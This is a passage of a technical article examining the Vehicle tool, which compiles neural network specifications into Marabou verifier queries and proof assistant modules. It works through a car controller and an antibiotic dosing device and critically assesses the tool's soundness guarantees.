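The 2022 compiler couldn't do any of this. It could remove a user's variable only if that variable was an input or output of the network, so even f(v + 2) produced an error. The original car controller took its inputs in metres, so its queries had bounds of ±3.25 and the output constraints y₀ + 2x₀ − x₁ ≤ −1.25 and y₀ + 2x₀ − x₁ ≥ 1.25. Marabou proved both in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. These constraints relate the output to the inputs, which according to the 2022 paper rules out verifiers that only compute a region containing every possible output. Daggitt and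 colleagues therefore chose Marabou as their first verifier.

Solving for the user's variables gets harder when there are more variables than equations. Suppose a user describes the current reading as a true position q, at most 3 metres from the centre, plus a sensor error e of at most 0.25. The equation x₀ = (q + e + 4)/8 gives q = 8x₀ − 4 − e, which leaves e with only inequalities:

8x₀ − 7 ≤ e ≤ 8x₀ − 1 and −0.25 ≤ e ≤ 0.25.

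A suitable e exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds any upper limit. This requires 8x₀ − 7 ≤ 0.25 and −0.25 ≤ 8x₀ − 1, which gives the same bounds as before, 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625. This method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and the 2025 paper lists it alongside Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. The algorithm in the 2024 paper only solves equations and stops with an error if no equation determines a variable, so whether Vehicle accepts a specification like this one may depend on the version.

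Large inputs can make compilation slow, because the time that Gaussian elimination takes can grow with the cube of the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. In most specifications about images, though, an equation determines the whole image. The compiler therefore tries to solve for a complete tensor first, and breaks it into rows and then single numbers only if that fails. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey tested this on robustness and monotonicity properties with 100 to 6,000 inputs, and compilation time grew linearly. When they forced the compiler to work number by number, compiling robustness properties quickly became impractical even for relatively small networks.

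Other specification languages, such as DNNV and CAISAR, mostly avoid this conversion. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these languages require the user's variables to enter the network directly or after a restricted set of transformations. A team could also add the scaling to the ONNX file as an extra first layer, so that the network takes metres as input. This is reasonable as long as the car also runs the extended file.

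Vehicle keeps one copy of the network, but the scaling must appear both in the specification and in the software that runs in the car. If the programmers divide by 10 instead of 8 in the car's software, or pass the readings in the wrong order, Marabou's proof will still succeed but will no longer apply to the car. Vehicle cannot detect this, because neither the specification nor the ONNX file has changed.

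### What Vehicle rejects

Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the compiler checks each one before writing the query. Both of the car's output constraints pass. Suppose a user wanted the controller always to steer towards the centre and wrote c(x, y) · x ≤ 0, so that the controller's output and the current reading never have the same sign. Vehicle would reject this constraint because it multiplies an output by an input. The user could state the same requirement in linear form as "if x > 0 then c(x, y) ≤ 0, and if x < 0 then c(x, y) ≥ 0". The limitation comes from Marabou, since the algorithm of Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey can produce non-linear constraints for the few verifiers that support them.

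Vehicle also rejects specifications that nest "for all" inside "there exists", or the reverse. An example is "there exists a limit L such that, for all inputs, the controller's output is at most L". Marabou can search for an input that makes the output exceed a given limit, but not for a limit that holds for every input. If the user chooses a limit, say 10, only the "for all" is left and Vehicle can compile the property. Vehicle does accept a "for all" statement joined by "and" to a separate "there exists" statement, because the compiler can send their queries to Marabou separately and combine the answers.

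A third kind of rejection occurs if the compiler can't solve for a user's variable. If the network reads p² instead of p, for example, a solver that handles only linear equations cannot recover p. A more powerful solver would let the compiler accept more of these specifications.

Explaining to a user why a specification is unacceptable can be difficult. Some of Vehicle's example specifications are over 300 lines long, and the cause may be far from where the problem appears. Suppose a helper function multiplies its two arguments. This is acceptable if one argument is a constant, but not if both depend on the network's inputs or outputs. The compiler expands the helper function before it checks linearity, so the offending constraint may look nothing like what the user wrote.

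*Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) uses the type checker to solve this problem. The compiler replaces the ordinary types in the specification with unknowns and runs the type checker again under different rules. In effect, the type of a number records whether it is constant, linear or non-linear. A constant times a linear number is linear, while the product of two linear numbers is non-linear. As the type checker finds the unknown types, it constructs a proof of its answer. If a constraint is non-linear, the proof contains the steps that led to that conclusion, and Vehicle converts them into an error message about the user's original text. The same method finds alternating quantifiers, using rules that track "for all" and "there exists".

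Users don't have to add annotations for this to work. But the check is conservative and can reject a specification that a more thorough analysis would accept, such as one in which two non-linear terms cancel.

### Proofs about the compiler

If the compiler made a mistake, Marabou could return a correct result for a query that doesn't match the specification. The same concern applies to training, because Vehicle can also compile the specification into a loss function. This function penalises the network for violating the property but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it.

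Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had defined a formal semantics for Vehicle's core language and for the outputs of both translations. They report proofs in Agda that both translations are sound, and that the loss function and the queries are equivalent "in some general sense". These proofs don't cover the export to proof assistants.

The proofs are in a public repository, vehicle-lang's *Vehicle Formalisation*, whose README describes a narrower scope. It describes a core language called Mini Vehicle, which has higher-order functions, linear expressions, Boolean constraints and conditionals, and lists quantifiers and uninterpreted functions as missing. An uninterpreted function is known only by its name and type, which is how a Vehicle specification treats a network. Unless the README is out of date, the Agda proofs cover the expansion of helper functions and the removal of conditionals,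 but not the negation of "for all", the introduction of network variables or the elimination of the user's variables.

For those steps, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey give an informal argument in the 2024 paper. Whenever the compiler adds an equation such as x₀ = (p₀ + 4)/8, it constrains a variable that didn't exist before, so the equation can't change the meaning of the rest of the specification. Every other step rewrites one part of the specification at a time, so one can check the steps separately. This is convincing as an informal argument, but they leave a fully formal proof to future work.

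Their argument also assumes that the equation solver is correct for the kind of number the network uses. The equation p = 8x − 4 exactly reverses x = (p + 4)/8 for real numbers, but not always for 32-bit floating-point numbers. For example, adding 4 to a position of 0.0000001 metres gives exactly 4 after rounding, so converting back gives 0. Vehicle's language assumes real numbers throughout, but deployed networks use lower-precision numbers. Daggitt and colleagues describe this mismatch as an open problem.

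The formalisation is in Agda, but the compiler is a separate Haskell program, so even a complete proof of the algorithm would not rule out bugs in the Haskell code. Users can inspect the generated queries, which Vehicle saves as files. This is easy for the car's two short queries, but not for a property of an image with thousands of pixels.

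## Carrying the verifier's answer back into Agda, with one ONNX file as the network

Marabou finds both of the car's queries unsatisfiable, so the trained controller has the required property, provided that Marabou and the Vehicle compiler are correct. The proof that the car stays on the road is in Agda, which has neither the network nor Marabou's answer. Vehicle therefore writes an Agda module that declares the network as a postulate. When Agda checks this module, it calls Vehicle to determine whether the verification result is still valid.

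### The generated module

The user first runs `vehicle verify` with the specification, the ONNX file and a location for the proof cache, then runs `vehicle export` to produce the Agda module from the cache. The Vehicle tutorial's chapter *Exporting to Agda* explains both commands using the car example. The lines below are adapted from a module in Daggitt and colleagues' 2026 paper.

```
postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

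abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "controller-result" }
```

An input vector holds two rational numbers and an output vector holds one. The rest of the module translates the specification's helper functions almost line by line, with 3.25 written as 13/4. `SafeOutput`, which returned true or false in Vehicle, now returns a statement that needs a proof.

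The postulate gives `controller` a type but no definition. That isn't enough to prove `safe`, because a controller that always returns 100 has the same type. The last line instead uses a macro, a small program that Agda runs while checking the file. The macro calls Vehicle, and if Vehicle confirms the recorded result, Agda accepts `safe` as proved. Logically, `safe` is a second postulate, except that Agda rejects it when the check fails. The module also has to enable the `--allow-exec` option, which lets Agda run outside programs.

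Exporting without a cache removes this check. According to the page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* in Vehicle's current manual, every property then becomes an ordinary postulate, so the car proof would type-check even if Marabou had never run.

Agda normally expands definitions when it compares two expressions, but the keyword `abstract` prevents it from expanding `safe` outside this module. The car proof can therefore use the statement of `safe` but can't depend on how Vehicle obtained it. Vehicle's developers could later replace that part with a genuine proof without breaking anything. The `abstract` block doesn't stop a user from changing the statement itself.

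The Agda model of the car calls its controller with two separate sensor readings, so the user writes a short function c that puts the readings into a vector, applies the scaling and takes the single entry of the network's output. `safe` then gives the bound required for the car proof, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 for readings of at most 3.25 in absolute value.

### What the cache records

In 2022 the cache was a single file that held the verification status together with the locations and hashes of the ONNX files. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

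Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* lists the contents of the cache, which is now a folder. For the car's property `safe`, the folder holds two query files and a plan for combining their answers. Verification adds a result file that records whether the property is true, and puts any counterexamples in their own folder. An index file stores the path and hash of the specification and of each network and dataset.

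Marabou runs only when the user runs `vehicle verify`. The macro in the Agda module runs `vehicle validate`, which finds the networks and datasets listed in the index, hashes them again and compares the results with the stored hashes. This takes far less time than verification. Daggitt and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Agda users often run the type checker several times a minute. Marabou needs about 20 seconds for the car, so if the macro ran Marabou, three checks would take a full minute, and the user can't work on the file while a macro is running.

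### When the network changes

Suppose the team retrains the controller and overwrites the ONNX file. The new hash differs from the stored one, so `vehicle validate` exits with an error and the macro fails. Agda then rejects `safe`, along with every proof that imports it.

The error means only that nobody has verified the new network yet, and the network may still be safe. To check, the team runs `vehicle verify` again. If Marabou finds both queries unsatisfiable, the old car proof works unchanged. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the team gets two sensor readings in metres for which the controller misbehaves. Either result settles whether the property still holds, which a broken lemma would not do.

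The team can also add layers or nodes without changing the Agda files. But adding an input changes the network's type, so they would have to edit both the specification and the car model.

Hashing sometimes forces unnecessary work, because editing a text description inside the ONNX file changes the hash even though the network still computes the same function. Moving or renaming the file also makes validation fail. A matching hash shows only that the bytes are the same, and Marabou and the car's software could still interpret them differently.

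A change to the network can also escape the check. According to the Vehicle manual, Agda calls the macro only when it first checks the generated module or when the module's text changes. If someone retrains the network during an Agda session, Agda may therefore continue to accept `safe` for the old network. The manual links to a proposed fix in Agda. Until that fix is available, a team can run `vehicle validate` directly before relying on a proof, for example in its automated tests.

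Another gap occurs during verification, because Vehicle loads the network from disk repeatedly and doesn't detect changes between loads. Marabou's first answer could then show that one network's output is never too low, and its second that a different network's output is never too high, though neither network would necessarily satisfy the whole property. According to the 2025 paper, Vehicle stores the hash of the network it used when compiling the queries. A permanent replacement should therefore fail the next validation, but if a training script overwrites the file and then restores it, the change could go undetected.

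It is less clear what happens if someone edits the specification. The index contains the specification's hash, but the manual's description of `vehicle validate` mentions rehashing only the networks and datasets. It is safest to verify and export again after any edit.

### Why the car stays on the road

Given `safe`, the rest of the proof is ordinary algebra and induction. Each step of the model updates the wind speed, position, sensor reading and velocity to w′ = w + d, p′ = p + v + w′, s′ = p′ + e′ and v′ = v + c(s′, s), where the wind shift d satisfies |d| ≤ 1 and the sensor error e′ satisfies |e′| ≤ 0.25.

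It isn't enough to assume that the car is on the road now, because it could be near the edge and moving outwards quickly. The induction needs three facts about the current state:

- The car is on the road, so |p| ≤ 3.
- The error in the latest reading, e = s − p, is at most 0.25 in size.
- |p + v + w| < 2.

The sum in the third fact is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't shift. At the start, the wind, position, velocity and sensor reading are all 0, so all three facts hold.

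Now suppose they hold at some step. The next position is p′ = p + v + w + d, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading s′ differs from p′ by at most 0.25, so it is at most 3.25 in size, and the same is true of the previous reading s. Both readings are therefore in the range that `safe` covers, which gives

c(s′, s) = −2s′ + s + ε, with |ε| < 1.25.

The second fact holds for the new reading by assumption, so only the third remains. The rule for the position gives v + w′ = p′ − p. Therefore

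p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (v + w′) + c(s′, s) = 2p′ − p − 2s′ + s + ε.

Substituting s′ = p′ + e′ and s = p + e cancels both positions:

p′ + v′ + w′ = −2e′ + e + ε.

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, so the third fact holds again. The next position adds one more wind shift, so its absolute value is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.

The proof doesn't limit the wind speed or the velocity separately. If the wind reaches 100, the velocity will be close to −100, so the two will nearly cancel. The controller doesn't need to measure the wind, because the difference between two readings reflects the combined effect of wind and velocity.

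The limit of 1.25 in the network property also comes from this calculation. Half the road is 3 metres wide, and the wind can account for 1 metre and the sensor errors for 0.75, which leaves 1.25 for the controller. A limit of 1.3 would allow the controller c(x, y) = y − 2x + 1.29, which can drive the car off the road. Suppose there is no wind for two steps, and the sensor error is 0.25 and then −0.25. The car is then at position 0.79 with a velocity of 1.25. If the wind now shifts by 1, the next position is 3.04, which is off the road.

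The theorem in Agda is that the car is on the road at the end of any finite list of wind shifts and sensor errors within the limits. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers every step of an unlimited drive. Marabou's part of the proof concerns only a single use of the network.

### The claim of three orders of magnitude

The 2022 controller, which Daggitt and colleagues built in TensorFlow, has over 20,000 nodes. They report that all its weights are different and non-zero, so disconnected nodes don't inflate the count. They describe the proof as an improvement of three orders of magnitude over earlier proofs in proof assistants about systems with neural networks.

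The node count is correct, but the comparison is misleading. Agda never represents the network; the generated module contains one line for it, which would be the same for a network of 20 nodes or 20 million. The 20,000 nodes measure what Marabou could handle on this property, and Marabou could have answered the same two queries without Agda. Earlier projects such as MLCert did put the weights inside the proof assistant, so the factor of a thousand compares a network checked by an external verifier with networks represented in the proof assistant itself.

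The car is probably also an easy case for Marabou. According to the Vehicle manual, networks with a few wide layers tend to be easier to verify than networks with many narrow ones, and verifiers answer faster when a network is far from violating the property. The controller has three layers and only two inputs. If training brought it close to y − 2x, it would have a margin of almost 1.25 on both sides. Its designers acknowledge that it is far larger than the task requires, so the 20 seconds are weak evidence about more realistic controllers with thousands of nodes.

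In their 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario. They believe theirs is the first modular proof to use both an automated and an interactive prover to verify a complete program containing a neural network. This describes the achievement better, and the proof would be just as significant if the controller had 20 nodes.

### What the proof relies on

Like any Agda proof, this one relies on Agda's type checker. For the theorem to hold of a real car, the trusted base also has to include the following:

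- **Marabou.** It has to answer both queries correctly and read the ONNX file correctly. In 2022 Marabou's C++ program could not read ONNX files directly, so the Vehicle team wrote that code themselves, using undocumented library functions.
- **Vehicle's two translations.** The queries and the Agda module must mean the same thing. The team has not formalised the correctness of the export to Agda.
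- **The cache.** The hashes that the manual lists cover the inputs to verification, with no mention of one for the result file. Anyone who can edit the cache can presumably change a false result to a true one.
- **The arithmetic.** Vehicle assumes real numbers, while deployed networks round. Agda's standard library has no standard real numbers, so the exported module uses rational numbers. Daggitt and colleagues consider this sound unless the network contains functions such as tanh, which can turn rational inputs into irrational outputs.
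- **The car.** It must run the verified file with the same scaling, and the model must describe its movement well enough. Vehicle hashes the file on the developer's disk, so someone has to make sure that the car has the same one.

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their approach enlarges the trusted base. They consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely, because Vehicle's language is small and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it. This is convincing for the car, since the Agda module keeps the specification's names and structure, and a person can compare the two in a few minutes. But the argument applies only to the translation into Agda. Marabou must still be trusted as much as before, though proof certificates may eventually reduce that need.

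### If Marabou is wrong

Suppose the ONNX file contains a network that always returns 0, and a bug makes Marabou report both queries as unsatisfiable. Vehicle records the property as true, and Agda accepts the whole proof. If the wind shifts by 1 in the first step and then stays constant, the car's positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it leaves the road on the fourth step.

This doesn't make Agda's logic inconsistent. The proof assumes that `controller` is some function that satisfies `safe`, and such functions exist, such as c(x, y) = y − 2x, adjusted for the scaling of the inputs. Anyone who could derive a contradiction from the two postulates could also derive it without them, by substituting this function for the postulated network. The theorem is still true of every controller that satisfies the property, but the file in the car doesn't satisfy it.

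This protection depends on the property being satisfiable. If a specification required an output to be both above 1 and below −1, no function could meet it, and a false "verified" would let the user prove anything in Agda. When a specification has several properties, a single function must be able to satisfy them all. A property that involves only fixed numbers, such as a parameter being positive, has no unknown function that could make it true, so a wrong answer contradicts arithmetic.

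The protection also depends on Agda being unable to run the network. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues expected adding this ability to take only "a bit of effort". The main text of their 2026 paper shows a design in which a macro named `callNetwork` replaces the postulate and runs the ONNX file, but the module in the appendix, which Vehicle 0.23.0 generated, still postulates the controller. The current manual lists Agda's inability to run the network as a limitation and describes removing it as a significant undertaking. The documentation for Vehicle 0.26.1 describes the same reliance on `vehicle validate`, so the basic design has changed little since 2022, apart from the names and the layout of the cache.

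Running the network from Agda would let users test it on particular readings, but a false "verified" could then lead to a contradiction. For readings of 3 and 2, Agda could calculate that the faulty controller returns 0, while `safe` implies that it returns less than −2.75. Together these give 0 < −2.75, from which any statement follows. Rounding could cause the same problem if the property held in exact arithmetic but narrowly failed for the network as executed. However, a user who tried 3 and 2 would discover the error, which is impossible with a postulate.

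### Editing the generated statement

A user can also make the proof unsound without any bug in Marabou. The macro checks that Vehicle has a valid result for the specification, but not that the statement in the Agda module is still the one Vehicle wrote. If someone deletes the condition `SafeInput x`, Agda accepts that the controller behaves well for every possible reading, which Marabou never checked. If someone changes both output limits from 5/4 to 0, `safe` becomes the claim that a number is both above and below 0. Agda would then accept any theorem about the car, whatever network the car uses.

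Daggitt and colleagues described this problem in 2022. Vehicle already stored a hash of the generated Agda code, but an Agda macro can't identify the file that called it, so Vehicle couldn't locate the code to hash it again. They hoped that a future version of Agda would solve this. The current manual doesn't list the Agda module among the files that Vehicle hashes, so the problem probably remains. Generated modules do begin with a comment warning users not to modify them.

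A team can reduce the risk by checking the whole final proof only through a build script that first verifies the network, exports a fresh module over the old one and deletes Agda's saved results. The export overwrites any edits to the statement, and deleting the saved results forces Agda to call the macro again.

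## One specification for Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra

Vehicle originally exported specifications only to Agda, which its developers chose mainly because they knew it well. Agda is a poor fit for physical systems because its standard library lacks real numbers, tensors and differential equations. In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues added exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial proof assistant that firms such as Goldman Sachs use to verify financial software. They proved in all four that the car stays on the road. They then used Rocq's much larger mathematical libraries to verify a device that doses an antibiotic.

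To export a specification, the compiler first translates it into an intermediate language that suits any proof assistant, and a short function then writes the result in the notation of a particular assistant. The first step is harder because the compiler has to decide what each Boolean in the specification should become.

### Booleans and propositions

In a Vehicle specification, `x <= 0` and `forall x . f x <= 0` have the same type, Bool. Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans from propositions. A Boolean is either true or false, and the proof assistant can calculate which. A proposition is a statement that needs a proof, and there may be no way to calculate whether it is true. The statement of a theorem must be a proposition, but the condition of an `if` must be a Boolean because the proof assistant has to work out which branch to take.

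Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a specification in which one function has to be both. Here f is a network:

```
neg b  = not b
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1
safe   = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

In `calc`, the function `neg` is part of the condition of an `if`. Agda can calculate whether a given rational number is at most 0, so `neg` can take a Boolean and return a Boolean. In `safe`, the argument of `neg` covers every number and mentions the network, which has no definition in Agda. No calculation inside Agda can decide it, so here `neg` has to turn one proposition into another. The exported module therefore needs two functions:

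```
negBool : Bool → Bool
negProp : Set → Set
```

`Set` is Agda's type of propositions, among other things. Vehicle's developers chose not to make users write both versions because the distinction may be unfamiliar to machine learning users.

The compiler instead runs the type checker a second time under different rules, as it does to detect non-linear constraints. It first replaces `not`, `<=` and the other Boolean operations with overloaded versions that work on either Booleans or propositions. Nothing in the definition of `neg` determines which kind it needs, so the type checker gives `neg` an extra argument that specifies the kind. The rule for `if` requires a Boolean, so the argument is set to Boolean in `calc`, while the rule for `forall` always produces a proposition, so it is set to proposition in `safe`.

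A final pass, called monomorphisation, makes a separate copy of `neg` for each kind the specification uses and removes the extra argument. If a user writes a `forall` inside an `if` condition, the two rules conflict, and Vehicle should report an error instead of generating code that the proof assistant would reject.

In the published definitions of the overloaded operations, the Boolean version of "implies" is "or", which would turn "if a then b" into "a or b". This is probably a misprint. It wouldn't affect the car's property, because the implication there is inside a `forall` and so uses the propositional version.

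The distinction between propositions and booleans matters less in Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Isabelle/HOL gives formulas the type bool, and Imandra represents every proposition as a function that returns true or false.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Daggitt and colleagues state a soundness theorem for this translation. If a specification s is well typed and translates successfully to s′, then s′ is also well typed and equals s except in the Boolean expressions. Each Boolean expression in s corresponds to one or more expressions in s′ with the same meaning. There can be more than one because the translation may turn a function like `neg` into two functions.

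The proof is a short informal argument, and it assumes that the type checker, the constraint solvers and monomorphisation are sound. Since the translation consists largely of these parts, the theorem supports the design but gives little assurance that the Haskell code is free of bugs. The theorem also covers the translation only as far as the intermediate language, not the functions that write out the final text for each proof assistant.

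This last step seems to deserve more attention. The paper's appendix prints the car's exported specification for all four proof assistants, including the function that scales sensor readings from metres to network inputs. The Agda and Imandra versions correctly compute (x + 4)/8. The Rocq version omits the parentheses around the sum, so it computes x + 4/8, or x + 0.5. A reading of 3 metres should become 0.875 but becomes 3.5, far outside the range of inputs that Marabou checked.

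The parentheses may be missing only from the appendix. But if the compiler omitted them, the proof about the car would probably still succeed, because it relies on the bound in `safe` and doesn't depend on the definition of the scaling function. Rocq would then accept a theorem about a car with the wrong software. A user can catch such mistakes by proving a few simple facts about the exported functions, for example that a reading of 4 metres scales to 1.

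### The four back ends

The table below gives the comparison by Daggitt and colleagues. Each proof assistant's companion library supplies the definitions that Vehicle needs in that assistant, mainly of tensors.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent types | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tensor library already available | no | no | yes | no |
| Lines of code for tensors | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
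| Other lines in the proof assistant | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Lines of Haskell in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Proof cache connected | yes | yes | no | no |

They conclude that each integration took 775 lines of proof assistant code on average, but the two rows of proof assistant code add up to 4,254 lines, or about 1,064 per integration. They count only 178 lines for Isabelle/HOL, presumably because the other 783 belong to the existing library, but leaving those out still gives an average of 868. In his slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) says that adding a proof assistant takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines of proof assistant code. The 200 excludes the tensor libraries, and Imandra needed more than that even without one. Vehicle's support for training and verification is much larger, at 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python.

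Dependent types make the translation simpler because a tensor's type can include its dimensions. In Rocq, the new tensor library stores every tensor as a matrix with its entries in a fixed order, so it can reuse many facts from the existing matrix library. The developers of MathComp, the mathematical library that Vehicle uses in Rocq, have since adopted the tensor library.

Isabelle/HOL has one type for all tensors of real numbers, whatever their shape. Adding tensors with different shapes returns an unspecified value instead of a type error. Vehicle's own type checker rules out such additions, but the export to Isabelle must still record that the car's controller returns exactly one number. It therefore defines a new type for each shape, such as tensors with dimensions [2], and sets up automatic conversions between these types and ordinary tensors. Imandra stores a tensor as a list of dimensions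 and a list of entries, with functions that check whether the two lists are consistent.

The back ends also differ in how they state the result about the network. Imandra declares the network as a function with no visible definition and adds the verified property as an axiom. Rocq can do the same. Isabelle/HOL uses a locale, a named collection of unknowns and assumptions. The controller is an unknown and `safe` is an assumption about it, so anything the user proves inside the locale holds for every controller that satisfies `safe`. This is the second half of the split proof: for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

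The locale is the safest of these forms. If Marabou wrongly verified an impossible specification, an axiom stating it, as in Agda, would make the whole development unsound. In Isabelle, the error would affect only theorems that depend on the locale. But Isabelle never proves that the actual car is safe, so the user has to combine its theorem with Marabou's answer outside the proof assistant.

### Working without a cache

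With a proof cache, Agda rejects the exported module if the network file has changed. According to Vehicle's current manual, Rocq now has a similar check. If the user names a cache when exporting, each property becomes a lemma, which Rocq accepts only after a tactic has called `vehicle validate`. Otherwise each property becomes an axiom. Both Rocq files in the paper's appendix contain axioms, even the one for the medical device, whose export command named a cache. Vehicle 0.23 generated these files, and the tactic may have been added later. Users can look at an exported file to see which form it uses.

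Isabelle/HOL and Imandra have no connection to the cache. If a team retrains the car's controller, both still accept the old proof, because the exported file is ordinary text and hasn't changed. According to the manual, the user is responsible for keeping the Isabelle export up to date. A build script could catch a changed network file by running `vehicle validate` first and stopping if validation fails.

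### A medical device in Rocq

The medical device gives a patient doses of the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. Before each dose, a neural network takes as input the concentration of the drug in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the size of the dose. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, which is 30 in the exported file.

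The car moves in discrete steps, but a drug concentration changes continuously. The standard one-compartment model treats the body as a single volume V. If A is the amount of drug still waiting to enter the blood and C is the concentration, then

A′ = −kₐA and C′ = kₐA/V − kₑC,

where kₐ and kₑ determine how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. After a single dose D at time 0, the solution is

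C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The Rocq model starts from this solution. Daggitt and colleagues don't describe a Rocq proof that the solution satisfies the equations. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then decays towards 0. For several doses, the model sums one such curve per dose, each starting when the patient receives that dose.

To find a suitable network property, they assume that the time between doses is at least t*. Every earlier dose has then passed its peak by the time the next one is due. From that moment on, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall, so it never exceeds its present value C. The new dose never contributes more than its own peak. The total therefore stays within the limit as long as

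C + C(dose, t*) ≤ 30.

This is the property ψ. Induction on the number of doses extends the argument to every moment between doses, so the Rocq theorem holds for any number of doses and any length of time.

Marabou's query contains no exponentials because the exported file fixes kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10, with a dose every 2 units of time. The peak comes after about 0.25 units, when the two exponentials are about 0.415 and 0.323, so each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. ψ then becomes the linear constraint C + 0.0415 · dose ≤ 30. If the concentration is 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 240.

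The exact exponentials are irrational in general, so the specification uses rational bounds such as 0.4149 and 0.4150. The Rocq library CoqInterval proves that the true values lie between them. Rocq must also check that the time between doses is at least t*, because t* may be irrational too. The full proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

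The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. Vehicle generated a loss function from the specification and used it to train the network, which Marabou then verified. This was meant to show that some network can satisfy the property, and the paper does not report whether the network's doses would treat an infection. A device that always gave a dose of 0.0005 would also satisfy every exported property.

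The theorem bounds the full concentration only for a patient who starts with no vancomycin in the blood. In the published definitions, the starting concentration affects the size of the first dose, but the total includes only the drug that the device has given. The theorem also covers only patients whose temperature and white blood cell count stay fixed throughout treatment, although the network property covers every value in the allowed range.

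The exported properties also don't match the condition in the Rocq theorem. Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification before verifying it. For concentrations from 29.7 to 30, the exported file requires a dose below 0.001, while another property requires every dose to be greater than 0. But at a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose takes the total above 30, so this network can't satisfy the theorem's condition there. They say the properties are sufficient for the theorem, but don't explain how the proof handles this case.

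For these numbers, the gap should be easy to close. When the next dose is due, less than 1% of the previous dose's peak concentration is left. After the first dose, the network therefore receives only concentrations below 0.3, and a proof that limited the starting concentration to 29.7 would avoid the problem. The example is also easy because the drug hardly accumulates from one dose to the next.

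The published verification command also has the two coefficients swapped, with kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5. This is probably a misprint, because Vehicle stores the parameter values in the cache and the export reads them from there. If Marabou had used the swapped values, it would have allowed doses almost 30% too large.

The same proof would be much harder to write in Agda or Imandra. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Isabelle/HOL already has most of the necessary mathematics, while Agda lacks it. Imandra has real numbers, but its standard libraries have no exponentials, logarithms or derivatives.

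### Should the compiler be inside the proof assistant?

Most projects that connect automated solvers to proof assistants build the specification language into the proof assistant itself. Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons for keeping Vehicle outside:

- Proof assistants struggle to represent realistic networks, which can have millions of parameters. PyTorch, a common training framework, has 3,500 operators.
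- Training a network to satisfy the specification requires machine learning libraries, which no proof assistant they know of supports.
- Compiling a specification with large inputs may take too long inside a proof assistant.
- The finished network may have to run on custom hardware, which proof assistants don't support either.
- Anything built inside one proof assistant would be useless in the others.
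- Machine learning practitioners could benefit from Vehicle's training and verification tools, but are unlikely to want to work in a proof assistant.

These reasons conflate where to keep the network with where to run the compiler, which are separate decisions. Size, training and custom hardware are good reasons to keep the network in an external file, but they don't require an external compiler. A compiler written in Lean, for example, could also read an ONNX file, write Marabou queries and generate a loss function for PyTorch.

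The argument from size is also weaker for the paper's networks than for networks in general. The medical network has 5 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 = 8,896 weights, only slightly more than the 7,940 that Bagnall and Stewart put into Coq in 2019. Rocq could probably have stored it, although proving ψ there would have been much harder, with 192 ReLUs to consider. PyTorch's 3,500 operators aren't a fair comparison either, because every network in Vehicle also has to pass through a verifier, and verifiers support only some of those operators.

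Compilation speed is a plausible concern, but nobody has published a comparison, and the existing measurements cover only Vehicle's Haskell compiler. The same algorithm might be slow in Agda or Rocq, but Lean can compile programs to machine code.

Reuse is the strongest reason, because supporting each new proof assistant took only about 1,200 to 2,600 lines in total, while rebuilding the training and verification tools inside each one could take tens of thousands. There is less evidence that machine learning practitioners want such a tool. Daggitt lists 22 contributors from seven universities, a course at Edinburgh, and use by Schlumberger's research division and by Imandra, whose co-founder Grant Passmore co-wrote the paper. Most of these users seem to come from verification research.

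In return, Daggitt and colleagues accept a larger trusted base and the inability to reason about the inside of the network. The missing parentheses in the Rocq file weaken their argument that Vehicle's small language makes a mismatch with the proof assistant unlikely. A small language leaves fewer places for translation errors, but one wrong operator can change what a theorem means.

Other tools remove the need to trust the solver. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (2026) uses a Rocq plugin that sends a formula to an external solver and rebuilds the solver's answer as a Rocq proof, which the kernel can check. Vehicle gives the kernel only an axiom or a cached result. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), Komendantskaya, one of Vehicle's developers, describes a long tradition of interleaving verification with executable code, which keeps the two consistent. An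 external compiler like Vehicle's loses part of that protection.

Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical system proof that needs to reason about the inside of the network. This seems right for systems like the car and the medical device, whose proofs use only bounds on the network's output. If part of a network did have a clear meaning, Daggitt and colleagues expect that one could split the network and specify each part separately.

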